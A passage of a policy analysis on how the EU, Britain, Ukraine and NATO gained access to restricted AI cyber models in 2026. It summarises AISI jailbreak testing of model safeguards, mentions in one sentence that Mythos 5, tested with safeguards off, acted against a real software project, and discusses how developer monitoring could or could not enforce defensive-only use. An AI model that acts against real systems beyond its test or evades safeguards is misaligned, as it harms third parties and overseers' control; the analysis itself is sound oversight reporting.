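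The strength of the sovereignty argument depends on what ENISA uses the model for. If a foreign supplier cuts off a ministry's payroll service, nobody gets paid. If ENISA loses a model that searches for flaws, it loses only future searches, and the flaws it has already fixed stay fixed. Refusing the model would not make Europe any more independent in the meantime. The argument is much stronger against letting the model monitor networks every day, and ENISA and CERT-EU have been using advanced models to do that for EU institutions since July.

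Privacy is a harder problem than continuity, because the supplier may still learn about flaws before the EU has fixed them. Downloadable models would avoid this, and *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that EU agencies were testing Chinese ones on secure infrastructure in October. The agencies wanted to assess what different technologies could and could not do, according to *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models* (Chang, 2026). But downloadable models lag behind the best closed ones, and running one locally still requires testing, access controls and oversight. Using Chinese models would also replace the EU's dependence on an ally with dependence on software from a country whose hackers it worries about.

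European companies offer a third, less developed route. The French bank BNP Paribas, for example, expanded its partnership with the Paris developer Mistral AI while preparing for more powerful cyber models. There is no sign yet that Mistral can match Mythos at writing exploits. For now, the realistic choice is probably to use American models on code that is not too sensitive and weaker local models on the rest.

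### What ENISA and the national agencies found

OpenAI's models have produced the best-documented results. By November, OpenAI was supplying ENISA, ANSSI and national cyber agencies in Germany and Poland. None of these agencies has published its full terms, but CERT Polska disclosed that it used the Government and Trust Agency Collaboration programme. This suggests that OpenAI runs a separate track for state bodies alongside the Daybreak rules for companies.

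ENISA also checked EU software with these models and found four flaws, which developers have since fixed, according to Clubic. The worst, which Clubic lists at 8.8 out of 10 for severity, was in Vulnerability-Lookup, an open-source program for tracking software vulnerabilities. The program accepted account-recovery links that had already been used, so an attacker who got hold of an old link could reset the password and take over the account. The finding was useful, but this is a well-known type of mistake that a careful human reviewer might have spotted.

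The six flaws CERT Polska reported in RouterOS, the system on MikroTik's routers, were more serious. According to the team's *Critical vulnerabilities in MikroTik RouterOS are being actively exploited* (2026), an attacker could combine two of them to take full control of a router without a password, if the router accepted remote logins over SSH, a common protocol. One flaw was that RouterOS checked only part of a user's login key, so an attacker could make a different key that passed the check. A scan cited in Help Net Security's *Hackers exploit RouterOS flaws to hijack MikroTik devices without authentication* found at least 122,500 MikroTik devices with SSH open to the internet on 5 September, but did not check how many were vulnerable.

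The Polish researchers used GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol in an isolated laboratory of MikroTik machines. The AI agent created and restored the machines, compared software versions, read the compiled code and wrote scripts to confirm suspected flaws. It worked particularly well to model each protocol as a series of steps and check what happened when the agent skipped a step, repeated it or took it out of order.

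People still did the most laborious parts. They prepared background material on RouterOS, designed the laboratory, chose where to look and checked every result on a real system. An agency without staff who can do this would benefit much less from access.

CERT Polska traced successful attacks back to at least 2 September, the day before MikroTik published its notice, which limited the benefit. The dates don't show whether the attackers found the flaws themselves or worked backwards from patched software. In October MikroTik corrected the fix version it had given for one of the six flaws, according to its *September 2026 vulnerability* (2026), so some administrators who thought they were protected may have needed another update.

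In November, ENISA and CERT-EU reviewed 27 software projects using several frontier models, including OpenAI's, and tools such as a security plug-in for OpenAI's coding agent. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 potential issues and confirmed 95% of them as real, according to Help Net Security's *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*.

That rate is slightly above the 91% that checkers confirmed among the serious findings in Anthropic's open-source scan, and it suggests that maintainers received few false alarms. However, ENISA's director, Juhan Lepassaar, has warned that AI also produces false or exaggerated reports, according to UA.News' *Palo Alto Networks reports tenfold rise in incidents*. ENISA's reviewers presumably avoided this problem by discarding weak reports before sending the rest to maintainers, which many people with an AI scanner do not do.

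The 95% figure covers only the issues maintainers assessed. If they assessed the clearest reports first, the rate for the rest would be lower. The figure is the share of those reports that were correct, so it does not measure how many flaws the models missed, how serious the confirmed ones were or whether an attacker could have used them. The review tested source code, not live applications, according to Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026), so it would not have caught errors in how institutions had installed the software.

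The totals combine several models' results, so they don't show whether Mythos 5 was worth the long negotiation, or how many of the same flaws an ordinary code scanner, a human auditor or a generally available model would have found. To find out, ENISA would have to test Mythos 5 and each alternative separately on the same projects, with similar budgets, and have maintainers judge the reports without knowing where they came from. The comparison would also help the Commission decide how much to concede for access to the next restricted model.

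Access did not keep attackers out of the Commission either. On 22 October the Commission detected an attack that used a publicly available AI tool, and it took several applications offline as a precaution. Politico reported that the tool was ARTEX, an AI program for testing systems for weaknesses, according to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026). Regnier said investigators had so far found no evidence of a data breach affecting Commission staff as a whole. He refused to say whether the Commission defends itself with AI, so outsiders can't tell whether ENISA's and CERT-EU's models helped detect the attack or failed to prevent it.

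The attackers did not need a restricted model, and many organisations that ENISA advises are slow to fix publicly known flaws. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) reports that 45% of companies that manage IT for others took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, according to an ENISA survey. At that pace, a flaw that ENISA helps to fix would remain open at some of these companies for months.

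## Britain's access given, withheld and restored

Britain had access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, five months before the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got a Mythos model. The EU spent the summer working out how to test such models securely, while Britain already had its AI Security Institute (AISI), which the American developers had worked with for years. But Anthropic did not give AISI access when it launched Mythos 5.1 in September. It then emerged that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. The White House dropped the request in October.

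### What AISI offers the developers

The British government set up AISI in 2023, after the first international AI safety summit. Leading developers have let it test models before release, but no British law requires it. Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*, citing The Times, reports that in February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the government would make the voluntary agreements compulsory and that he was confident Trump would not object. The government had not done this when the American request became public nineteen months later.

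Bloomberg, in a story carried by Business Standard, calls AISI the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. A commentator quoted by TNW thought it had more overall capacity than CAISI, the American testing centre.

Developers get free expert testing in return. AISI's staff look for jailbreaks, ways to make a model ignore its safety rules, so the developer can fix them before customers find them. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that by December 2025 the institute had found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. But over several generations of models, the time its testers took to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly any request, had risen from minutes to several hours.

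The developers also get an independent check on their claims. When sceptics doubted Anthropic's description of Mythos Preview, results from AISI, which had no product to sell, supported much of it. Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said later in April that many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute's work, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

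However, an American developer that skips the British test can now get much of this from CAISI, the US government's tester. CAISI has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, and both companies have since updated them. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By then the US export order had led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone.

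### Where testing turns into use

The NSA's British counterparts said in April that they had access to Mythos Preview through AISI. The NSA's closest equivalent in Britain is GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, which includes the NCSC. AISI also works with the NCSC on advice to businesses, so it has regular contact with GCHQ, which both defends British networks and spies on foreign ones.

The civilian side of this work is much better documented. In the spring, staff from nine government organisations met weekly for a month to scan public government code with advanced models, with help from AISI and NCSC specialists. The UK government reports that they made 407 findings and spent £13,000 on model usage. In the code behind one important digital service, an outsider could make the automated build system run their own commands by posting a specially written comment. The departments fixed all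 the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited them.

The sessions fixed real vulnerabilities, but the organisers also wanted to learn how well test scores predict useful results on real code. The sessions were both evaluation and operational use, like AISI's test of its own platform. An agreement meant to separate the two would also have to specify who may receive the results.

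The organisers limited the first round to published code so that the developers' logs would hold little that an attacker could not already read. They planned to include private code in the second round, which would make the logs far more sensitive. In June, Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said that models were finding flaws inside government that would once have taken "weeks or months" to find (Witts, 2026, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*). By October, two government pilots had found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities.

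This loose arrangement let British agencies use a new model sooner, because they did not have to negotiate separate agreements. But it also gives American officials good reason to assume that anything AISI receives may reach GCHQ, so a decision about access for the testing institute becomes a decision about access for the whole British state.

### Mythos 5.1 and the letter to Parliament

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, describing it as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and promising to work with the US government to add domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received the model for testing, although similar American bodies had. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI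 out of its pre-release tests.

According to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the newspaper reported that the decision caused concern in Whitehall and at the institute. Some British officials saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. An American lawyer quoted by TNW instead blamed Britain's regulation of online speech, but nothing else made public supports this.

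On 7 September Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, to complain that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to a meeting request. Byrne's letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), was about an inquiry into AI and the workforce and did not mention Mythos.

De Zoete acknowledged in a letter to the committee the same month that AISI did not have access to the model. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. He added that AISI talked to Anthropic and other companies every day and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. He also wrote, as quoted by Mint, that AISI's "trusted relationships" let it test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps".

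His explanation is accurate but incomplete. ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1 either, but AISI had previously received Anthropic's models ahead of the partners in order to test them. A rule about which customers may use a product does not explain why that testing stopped. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation.

### The White House request

A likely explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that ONCD, the White House cyber office, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The White House did not reply to Bloomberg, and OpenAI declined to comment.

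The timing was awkward for Britain. On 22 September Prime Minister Andy Burnham had met Trump in New York, and he used the trip to argue that AISI should play a leading part in international AI safety. The same day, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House wanted to review these models first, according to Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

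A senior administration official told Politico that the request was made "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The second claim is hard to reconcile with AISI's testing of Fable 5 before its launch in June and of GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September, two days after the Mythos 5.1 launch. American reviewers may have already finished with Astra, the policy may have been newer than the official suggested, or Anthropic may have applied it more strictly than OpenAI because it had already received an export order.

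### The October change of course

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, so American developers could again give AISI access to their models before release. The Reuters account, published in the Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), has no comment from Trump's representatives or either company. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, confirmed the change in a speech in London the next day. He said the government had been working with Washington and the developers "to retain access", and mentioned talks at the United Nations and a gathering of AI developers that King Charles had hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland.

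The terms do not seem to be public. American officials may still go first but work faster, or the two governments may now test at the same time. NDTV Profit reported that The Telegraph described the result as preferential access for AISI, so other allies probably gained nothing directly from it.

Narayan said AISI was already testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google had planned to limit that model to vetted cybersecurity experts, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. The Argon testing is limited evidence of a reversal, because press reports of the September request named only OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI's December results for GPT-6.2 Astra are better evidence, at least for OpenAI.

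| Model | Launch | AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April, selected organisations | Before launch, and later a newer build |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June, public | Before launch |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, US organisations only | Not before launch |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Before launch |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Unclear; the White House had asked for US review first |
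| Gemini 4 Argon | Restricted by Google | In testing by 12 October |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Results published in December; unclear whether testing began before launch |

It is unclear whether AISI has since received Mythos 5.1, or a later Mythos model before its launch. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports only that the institute again has early access to major American models.

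### What reviewing first protects

The White House wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before partners saw the models, which is a reasonable aim. A new model may find unknown flaws in American agencies' software, and officials who get it first can look for those flaws while few other people have the tool. They could want this without distrusting Britain, because every additional organisation with early access has accounts that somebody could steal and staff who could make mistakes. AISI sometimes tests models with their safeguards off, and in one such test Mythos 5 acted against a real software project.

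The benefit depends on how fast the reviewers can fix what they find. The June executive order allows them up to 30 days. Narayan said in October that the British government's vulnerability-monitoring service had cut the time to fix a known weakness from 50 days to eight. An agency that took 50 days would still have most of its weaknesses unfixed when a 30-day review ended, while one that took eight could fix many of them. Flaws in commercial software take longer because the agency has to wait for the manufacturer.

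A delay also protects very little once a general model such as GPT-6 Sol is on sale, because anyone with an account can use it. AISI loses only access before launch and access to any version with fewer safeguards. The reason given fits a restricted model such as Mythos 5.1 much better.

TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reports that the American review also does not cover models with downloadable weights. These models are catching up with closed ones. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The United States can therefore delay its allies' access to a model past the point when its adversaries can download a comparable one.

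### What the delay costs

Suppose American reviewers use a new AI model to find a flaw in a type of router that both governments own. If they report it to the manufacturer, Britain gets the fix at the same time as the United States, and the delay in Britain's access to the model has done little harm. If they only change the settings on their own routers, or the NSA keeps the flaw for spying, British networks stay exposed until somebody else finds it. The two countries share intelligence, so a break-in at a British agency could expose American secrets too.

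Losing access probably hurt British defenders less than British testers. According to the UK government's account of the code-scanning sessions, many models at or near the frontier do this work about equally well if their users set up the process properly, so a department could keep scanning with an older model. But AISI cannot test a model without access to it, and the NCSC relies partly on AISI's measurements when it warns British companies.

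The United States also loses something, because if AISI does have more capacity than CAISI, an American review without the British one is likely to miss some jailbreaks, and American customers then get a model with those weaknesses. Testing in both countries at once seems likely to serve the official aim nearly as well, since British testers would be looking for flaws in much of the same software and the two governments could agree to report them to one place. The main argument against it is the risk of leaks, which is real but seems modest for hosted access by a small, known group of government staff.

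### Why the companies complied

As far as anyone has reported, the September request had no legal force. An administration official said that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies", according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful*. But CNBC's sources said the administration now decided who received the most advanced models and had to approve the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

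The two accounts can both be true, because a company may be free to refuse and still have strong reasons not to. Anthropic had already been through one export order and could receive another, whereas by leaving AISI out it lost only a free test and some goodwill in London. OpenAI made a similar choice in June when it limited the release of GPT-5.6, even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

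Britain had no penalty of its own to counter American pressure. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued in September that an institute that depends on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law probably wouldn't make a company defy Washington, but American officials would then be asking the company to break an ally's law, which they might be slower to do by private request. They might need a formal order instead, which the company or Britain could challenge openly.

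### The cryptographic weaknesses of December

In December Britain learned of a discovery made by an AI model but did not get access to the model. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography uses mathematics to scramble data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and to prove that a message or program is genuine. The weaknesses do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which NIST designed to resist quantum computers using different mathematics. The companies described their findings in a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December.

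They had told the US government first and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". On 2 December the NSA, CISA and ONCD announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use, but said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move to post-quantum methods faster (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

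Britain learned of the discovery from the United States, not from the companies. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists on 3 December that the agency's American partner had shared it through classified channels. He confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but would not name the algorithms. Questions about who had made it and why the details were secret were "for NSA", according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Burnham's office also adopted the American assessment of the risk.

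The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders can't tell how long Washington knew before it told London. At least one American company, Cloudflare, also got a briefing. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that the company had been "briefed on something" and that it was "a big deal", according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. It isn't known which other allied governments were told before the announcement.

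The case for secrecy is stronger here than with an ordinary software flaw. A manufacturer can repair a flaw in its product and send the fix to everyone, but a weakness in the mathematics can't be repaired, so each organisation has to replace the affected method, which can take years. Publishing the details would help attackers throughout that time.

Britain can do a lot without those details, because the remedy, post-quantum encryption, is the same whatever the attack looks like. Whitehouse said that it already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, told organisations to adopt its recommended post-quantum settings for web connections and to ask their cloud providers about their plans. British organisations can also read the NSA's public guidance, which lists methods to find and remove, including some that websites and software makers use widely.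 The guidance does not say that anybody has broken those methods.

However, a British hospital or bank cannot tell from this which of its systems to change first. The NCSC evidently knows more than it has published, but it can't pass on classified information to every organisation it advises. The NSA also warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted messages now to read later. An organisation cannot work out which of its old messages are at risk without knowing which methods are weak and what an attack would cost.

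Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what they found, have brought forward their own move from several years away to the first half of 2027. The NCSC has kept its deadlines of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems and 2035 for the rest, though Whitehouse insisted that they "aren't optional". The companies' systems are probably easier to change than a health service's, and Whitehouse expected any use of the weaknesses to remain "the domain of national security". The NCSC may well be right to keep its deadlines, but outside experts cannot check its judgement.

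British officials and companies could assess a different discovery that week for themselves, because they could read both the research and the criticism of it. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers, one of which described a theoretical quantum attack on the post-quantum standards. Anthropic had already shown the results to a group of outside cryptographers and the US government. The NCSC concluded that the attack needed resources beyond "any realistic future computer", according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. Vadim Lyubashevsky, a cryptographer at IBM, said that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall well short of what the attack required.

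An ally would also find it difficult to rediscover the secret weaknesses, because both companies are strengthening their models' safeguards against helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A tester with early access to a less restricted model might still find them, which gives Washington another reason to care about who tests new models first.

The New York Times reported that the NSA had made its own request, asking both companies to suspend their cryptography research, according to an AFP story in Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). AFP took the joint statement, which argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries, as a sign that the work was continuing. If so, the companies do turn down some government requests. Leaving out a British tester had little effect on them, whereas a halt would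 have delayed their research.

### Britain's alternatives

In his October speech, Narayan called dependence on technology developed abroad a question of national security and "democratic power". He promised to legislate "wherever necessary". But Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, told ITPro that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. Kyle's 2025 promise to make the testing agreements compulsory was still unfulfilled.

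The government is also putting £1.6 billion into British AI, £500 million for companies and £1.1 billion for hardware. That may eventually reduce Britain's dependence on American companies, but it gives AISI no frontier cyber model to test now. In April Kendall proposed working with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. Britain and these countries could share testing methods and perhaps bargain together. But the other countries' access also depends on American companies, and AISI's expertise would be less useful to them if AISI lost early access again.

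Bloomberg asked Narayan in October how long the agreement with the United States would last. He said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models. But he said a country that relied on "someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

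## Ukraine, NATO and the limits of defensive use

Project Glasswing and Daybreak are both restricted to defence. This barely affects an agency like ENISA, which has no hackers of its own. Ukraine is at war with Russia, and NATO is a military alliance whose members run hacking units, so both have reasons to use the same models for attack.

### OpenAI's offer to Ukraine

On 23 September 2026 OpenAI offered the Ukrainian government access to Daybreak for defending civilian infrastructure. It said it would work with the Ministry of Digital Transformation and give Ukrainian teams tools to find vulnerabilities and to develop and test fixes. On 8 July, OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) had already listed new cyber partnerships with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands and EU bodies, but not with Ukraine.

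The ministry suits a civilian-only offer because it runs the state's online services and commands neither soldiers nor spies. Its promise to protect hospitals and power stations is therefore easier to believe than the same promise from the defence ministry. But the ministry has not always limited itself to defensive work. Days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, its minister at the time, Mykhailo Fedorov, called on volunteers to join an "IT Army" that attacked Russian websites. No public evidence suggests that the ministry has used Daybreak for attacks.

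Ukraine's national response team, CERT-UA, handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025, about 16 a day, including attacks on hospitals, the energy sector and telecommunications. The total doesn't show how serious the incidents were or how many a better search for software flaws would have prevented.

Ukraine's access is free and includes GPT-5.6 Sol, according to a BBC report cited in *'Ukraine is already on the front line'* (Stan, 2026). The money probably comes from the $1 billion that OpenAI had set aside three weeks earlier for subsidised access. OpenAI has not said publicly how long the free access will last or whether Ukraine can get Daybreak Red, the tier with the most permissive models.

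OpenAI's product page reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed The Last Ones, AISI's small simulated network, in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. But with Blue access it still refused nearly all of OpenAI's advanced attack requests. OpenAI had also launched a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, the day before the offer. If the BBC named the strongest model in the deal, Ukraine got a rather cautious version of Daybreak.

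By November the ministry was using it. OpenAI's statement that month described flaws that ENISA and CERT Polska had found, but gave no results from Ukraine.

### NATO's access

The NATO Communications and Information Agency, which runs the alliance's networks, gives NATO's "core institutions" access to OpenAI's cyber models. OpenAI announced this on 17 November during a NATO technology conference in Izmir, Turkey, according to The Straits Times' *Defence alliance NATO partners with OpenAI on cybersecurity*. In March, Techzine's *After Pentagon deal OpenAI sets its sights on NATO* had reported that the company was considering a contract for NATO's unclassified networks. Sam Altman had first described the contract as covering all NATO's networks, but a spokesperson corrected him.

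It is unclear whether Daybreak now reaches any classified network, or which tier NATO has. Tucker (2026), in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*, implies that NATO has the top tier, but OpenAI mentions only "advanced cybersecurity models" in its statement. NATO may also have Anthropic's models through Project Glasswing, which it reportedly joined in June on undisclosed terms.

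OpenAI said NATO had used "up to 300 billion raw input and output tokens per month". "Up to" suggests that this was the busiest month, not an average. "Raw" probably means the total counts text every time the model processes it. An AI agent re-reads much of its earlier work at each step, so an agent that carries 100,000 tokens of code and notes through 100 steps uses about 10 million tokens on one job. At that rate, 300 billion tokens would cover about 30,000 jobs a month, or a thousand a day. The real number could be much higher or lower, since checking a security alert takes far less text than searching a large program.

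NATO has therefore gone well beyond a small trial, but the figure doesn't show how many flaws the agency found or fixed. The agency is still working out what it gets for the tokens. Its head, Dylan Browne, said NATO would build "a deeper understanding of token consumption" as its use grows and use this to "evaluate competing solutions", according to Yeni Şafak. NATO's annual cyber defence budget has grown from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to UNN's *NATO engages OpenAI and Microsoft amid cyber threats from Russia and China*.

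### What Crossed Swords trains

OpenAI also supported Crossed Swords, an annual exercise in Tallinn, Estonia, organised by the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE). The CCDCOE is a research and training body outside NATO's military chain of command. The 2026 exercise ran from 2 to 6 November and had more than 250 participants from over 40 countries, according to *AI Enters NATO’s Cyber Drill* (Teige, 2026). In a new training stream, participants used Daybreak to build, deploy and evaluate AI agents for cyber operations. OpenAI said the training emphasised human oversight. Its statement did not describe the exercise as offensive.

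The organisers of Crossed Swords have described it as an offensive exercise for years. In NATO CCDCOE's *Cyber defence training continues as exercise Crossed Swords is executed remotely* (2020), the centre's head of exercises called it "an exercise focusing on offensive cyber operations". Teams that year took orders from a cyber command, chose targets, established a lasting presence in the enemy's systems and then tried to disrupt them as much as possible. In its headline for the 2024 edition, the centre said the exercise focused on "the entire offensive Cyber Kill Chain", meaning every stage of an attack.

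The 2025 Crossed Swords exercise trained participants in both defence and "full-spectrum offensive cyber operations", according to ERR News' *NATO's Crossed Swords cyber exercise gets underway in Tallinn* (2025). The centre's director, Tõnis Saar, said cyberspace called for "a wartime mentality, including strong offensive cyber capabilities". *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) again describes offensive training for the 2026 exercise, combined with physical military operations.

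Training attackers can serve defence. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation, Crossed Swords trains some of the skilled people who play the enemy in Locked Shields, a large defensive exercise the centre also runs. But Crossed Swords participants work with special forces, which people who only play the enemy don't need to do.

In 2025 NATO's Cyber Operations Centre and its Cyber Security Centre jointly led one of the exercise's two headquarters, so some of the people who protect NATO's networks have also practised directing attacks. The Cyber Security Centre belongs to the Communications and Information Agency, through which NATO gets Daybreak.

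AI had a much smaller role in 2025. *Exercise Crossed Swords* (Dall and Hladky, 2025), written by the exercise's directors, describes how staff planned an operation without AI and then with it, using downloadable models on the organisers' own modest server. The models took seconds to produce planning material that would have taken people hours, though experts still had to check it for errors and gaps. No developer could have monitored or stopped that work. By moving to Daybreak a year later, the organisers gave OpenAI some ability to do both, at least if they used hosted models.

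NATO's main defensive exercise, Cyber Coalition, took place about a month after Crossed Swords. About 1,800 people defended digital versions of their own countries against attacks on power grids and satellite communications. The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026) found AI "oddly peripheral" to the exercise.

Crossed Swords probably did not break Daybreak's rules. Users may work on systems they have permission to test, and the participants attacked simulated networks that the organisers had provided for the purpose. The rules restrict whom a user may attack, but they let soldiers practise attacks.

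### What the companies allow foreign militaries to do

OpenAI's general policy on governments is looser than Daybreak's rules. In July the company published its principles for national security partnerships, which do not "categorically exclude" intelligence work or offensive military operations. OpenAI argues against drawing the line between offence and defence, because the same operation can count as either depending on its purpose and context. It instead refuses to support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without proper human judgement, and uses that evade the law or official oversight. The surveillance ban protects people inside a government's own jurisdiction, so it would not stop an ally from spying on foreigners abroad.

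American allies do not qualify automatically. OpenAI also considers how democratic the country is, how well it protects individual rights, who oversees the agency and how risky the particular use would be. It may suspend or end a partnership that goes wrong. The company expects its decisions to build up into something like case law. It promises to share those precedents inside the company, not with the public, so an ally can't look up how OpenAI handled a similar request.

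Ukraine's civilian-only limit comes from the terms of one offer, not from a general ban on military customers. OpenAI already works for the Pentagon, and it could make a separate agreement with the Ukrainian armed forces without changing its principles.

Anthropic's written terms have been stricter. Glasswing partners may use Mythos only for defence. In 2024 Anthropic announced exceptions to its usage policy that let selected government agencies analyse foreign intelligence with Claude, but it kept its bans on designing weapons and on malicious cyber operations. An approved spy agency could therefore have used Claude to study intercepted documents but not to break into the network they came from. The NSA is reportedly interested in using Mythos offensively, which suggests that the US government may have got looser terms, and an allied agency could reasonably ask for the same.

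### How a defensive limit could work

A limit to defensive use would most naturally go in the contract, where the main penalty for a breach is loss of access. That threat is weak against Ukraine, because OpenAI would be taking a tool away from people defending hospitals and power stations during a war. It could more credibly suspend one team or block one type of request. But OpenAI would first have to discover the breach, and a government at war is unlikely to report its own.

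OpenAI can also block the riskiest tasks, as it appears to have done for Ukraine. In a reply to Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) described safeguards in its models as a second layer on top of its usage rules. But defenders need some of the blocked tasks, because proving that a flaw is real usually means writing an exploit. OpenAI's own researchers used Daybreak Red to find two previously unknown flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that can be combined to escape one of its protective barriers. The same combination would be useful to anyone attacking Chrome, but blocking such work would make Ukrainian defenders slower to tell serious flaws from harmless ones.

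Logs can't record what an engineer later does with a finished exploit. At NATO's volume, no human team could read all the requests, so software has to pick out the suspicious ones. Under OpenAI's principles, the company's visibility also "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings, where it would rely more on the government's own overseers.

A stricter control would confine the model to systems that the agency owns, or to sealed copies of them. This would stop an AI agent from attacking a Russian server directly, but it wouldn't limit how people use what the agency learns. Suppose a Ukrainian team tests a hospital's router, as the rules allow, finds a flaw and proves it with an exploit. If a Russian military depot uses the same router, the exploit will work there too, and Ukraine's army could use it without any access to OpenAI's models.

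A rule about reporting flaws might work better than these rules about use. The contract could require the agency to report each flaw to the software's maker within, say, 30 days. Once the maker issues a fix, the exploit stops working against anyone who installs it. OpenAI could partly check compliance by comparing the flaws in its logs with those that makers received. An agency could still hide its best discovery, and Russian organisations that update slowly would remain vulnerable. A published fix would also show Russian hackers what to attack on Ukrainian machines that haven't installed it. But the rule would at least shorten the time in which the army could use the flaw.

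### Whether the risks justify refusal

Ukraine has a strong claim to OpenAI's help even if OpenAI can't enforce the limit to defensive use well. Ukraine's army can already run downloadable models without safeguards, and so can Russia's. If OpenAI refused, the army would lose a few months' advantage at most, while hospitals and power companies would lose help they need now. The reported choice of GPT-5.6 Sol lowers the risk further.

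Much defensive work also needs no exploits. Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, NATO's assistant secretary general for cyber and digital matters, gave the example of an attack on Polish energy and heating plants in December 2025. Western intelligence services linked it to Turla, a hacking group controlled by Russia's FSB security service, and he said preparations had begun about nine months earlier, according to UNN's *NATO held the largest cyber exercise in the Alliance’s history in Estonia* (2026). If the attackers were inside the networks for part of that time, defenders may have had months to spot them. A model that reads logs and flags odd behaviour could help with that and would be of little use in an attack.

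NATO's case for access is that its members share networks, so a break-in at one can expose what the others have sent it. Ellermann-Kingombe also expects the time between a flaw's discovery and its first use in an attack to shrink to hours or even minutes, when it could once be years. An agency that waits for a published fix would then be too late.

The most serious risk is escalation. If an exploit Ukraine developed with Daybreak shut down a Russian power station, Moscow could blame an American company and retaliate against OpenAI or a NATO country's grid. Ellermann-Kingombe said that a large cyberattack could in some circumstances justify invoking Article 5, the alliance's promise of collective defence, so the retaliation might draw in every member. This seems unlikely, because Western governments already send Ukraine missiles, which give Russia a much better reason to retaliate. Unlike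 a missile, however, attack code can spread to computers that nobody meant to hit.

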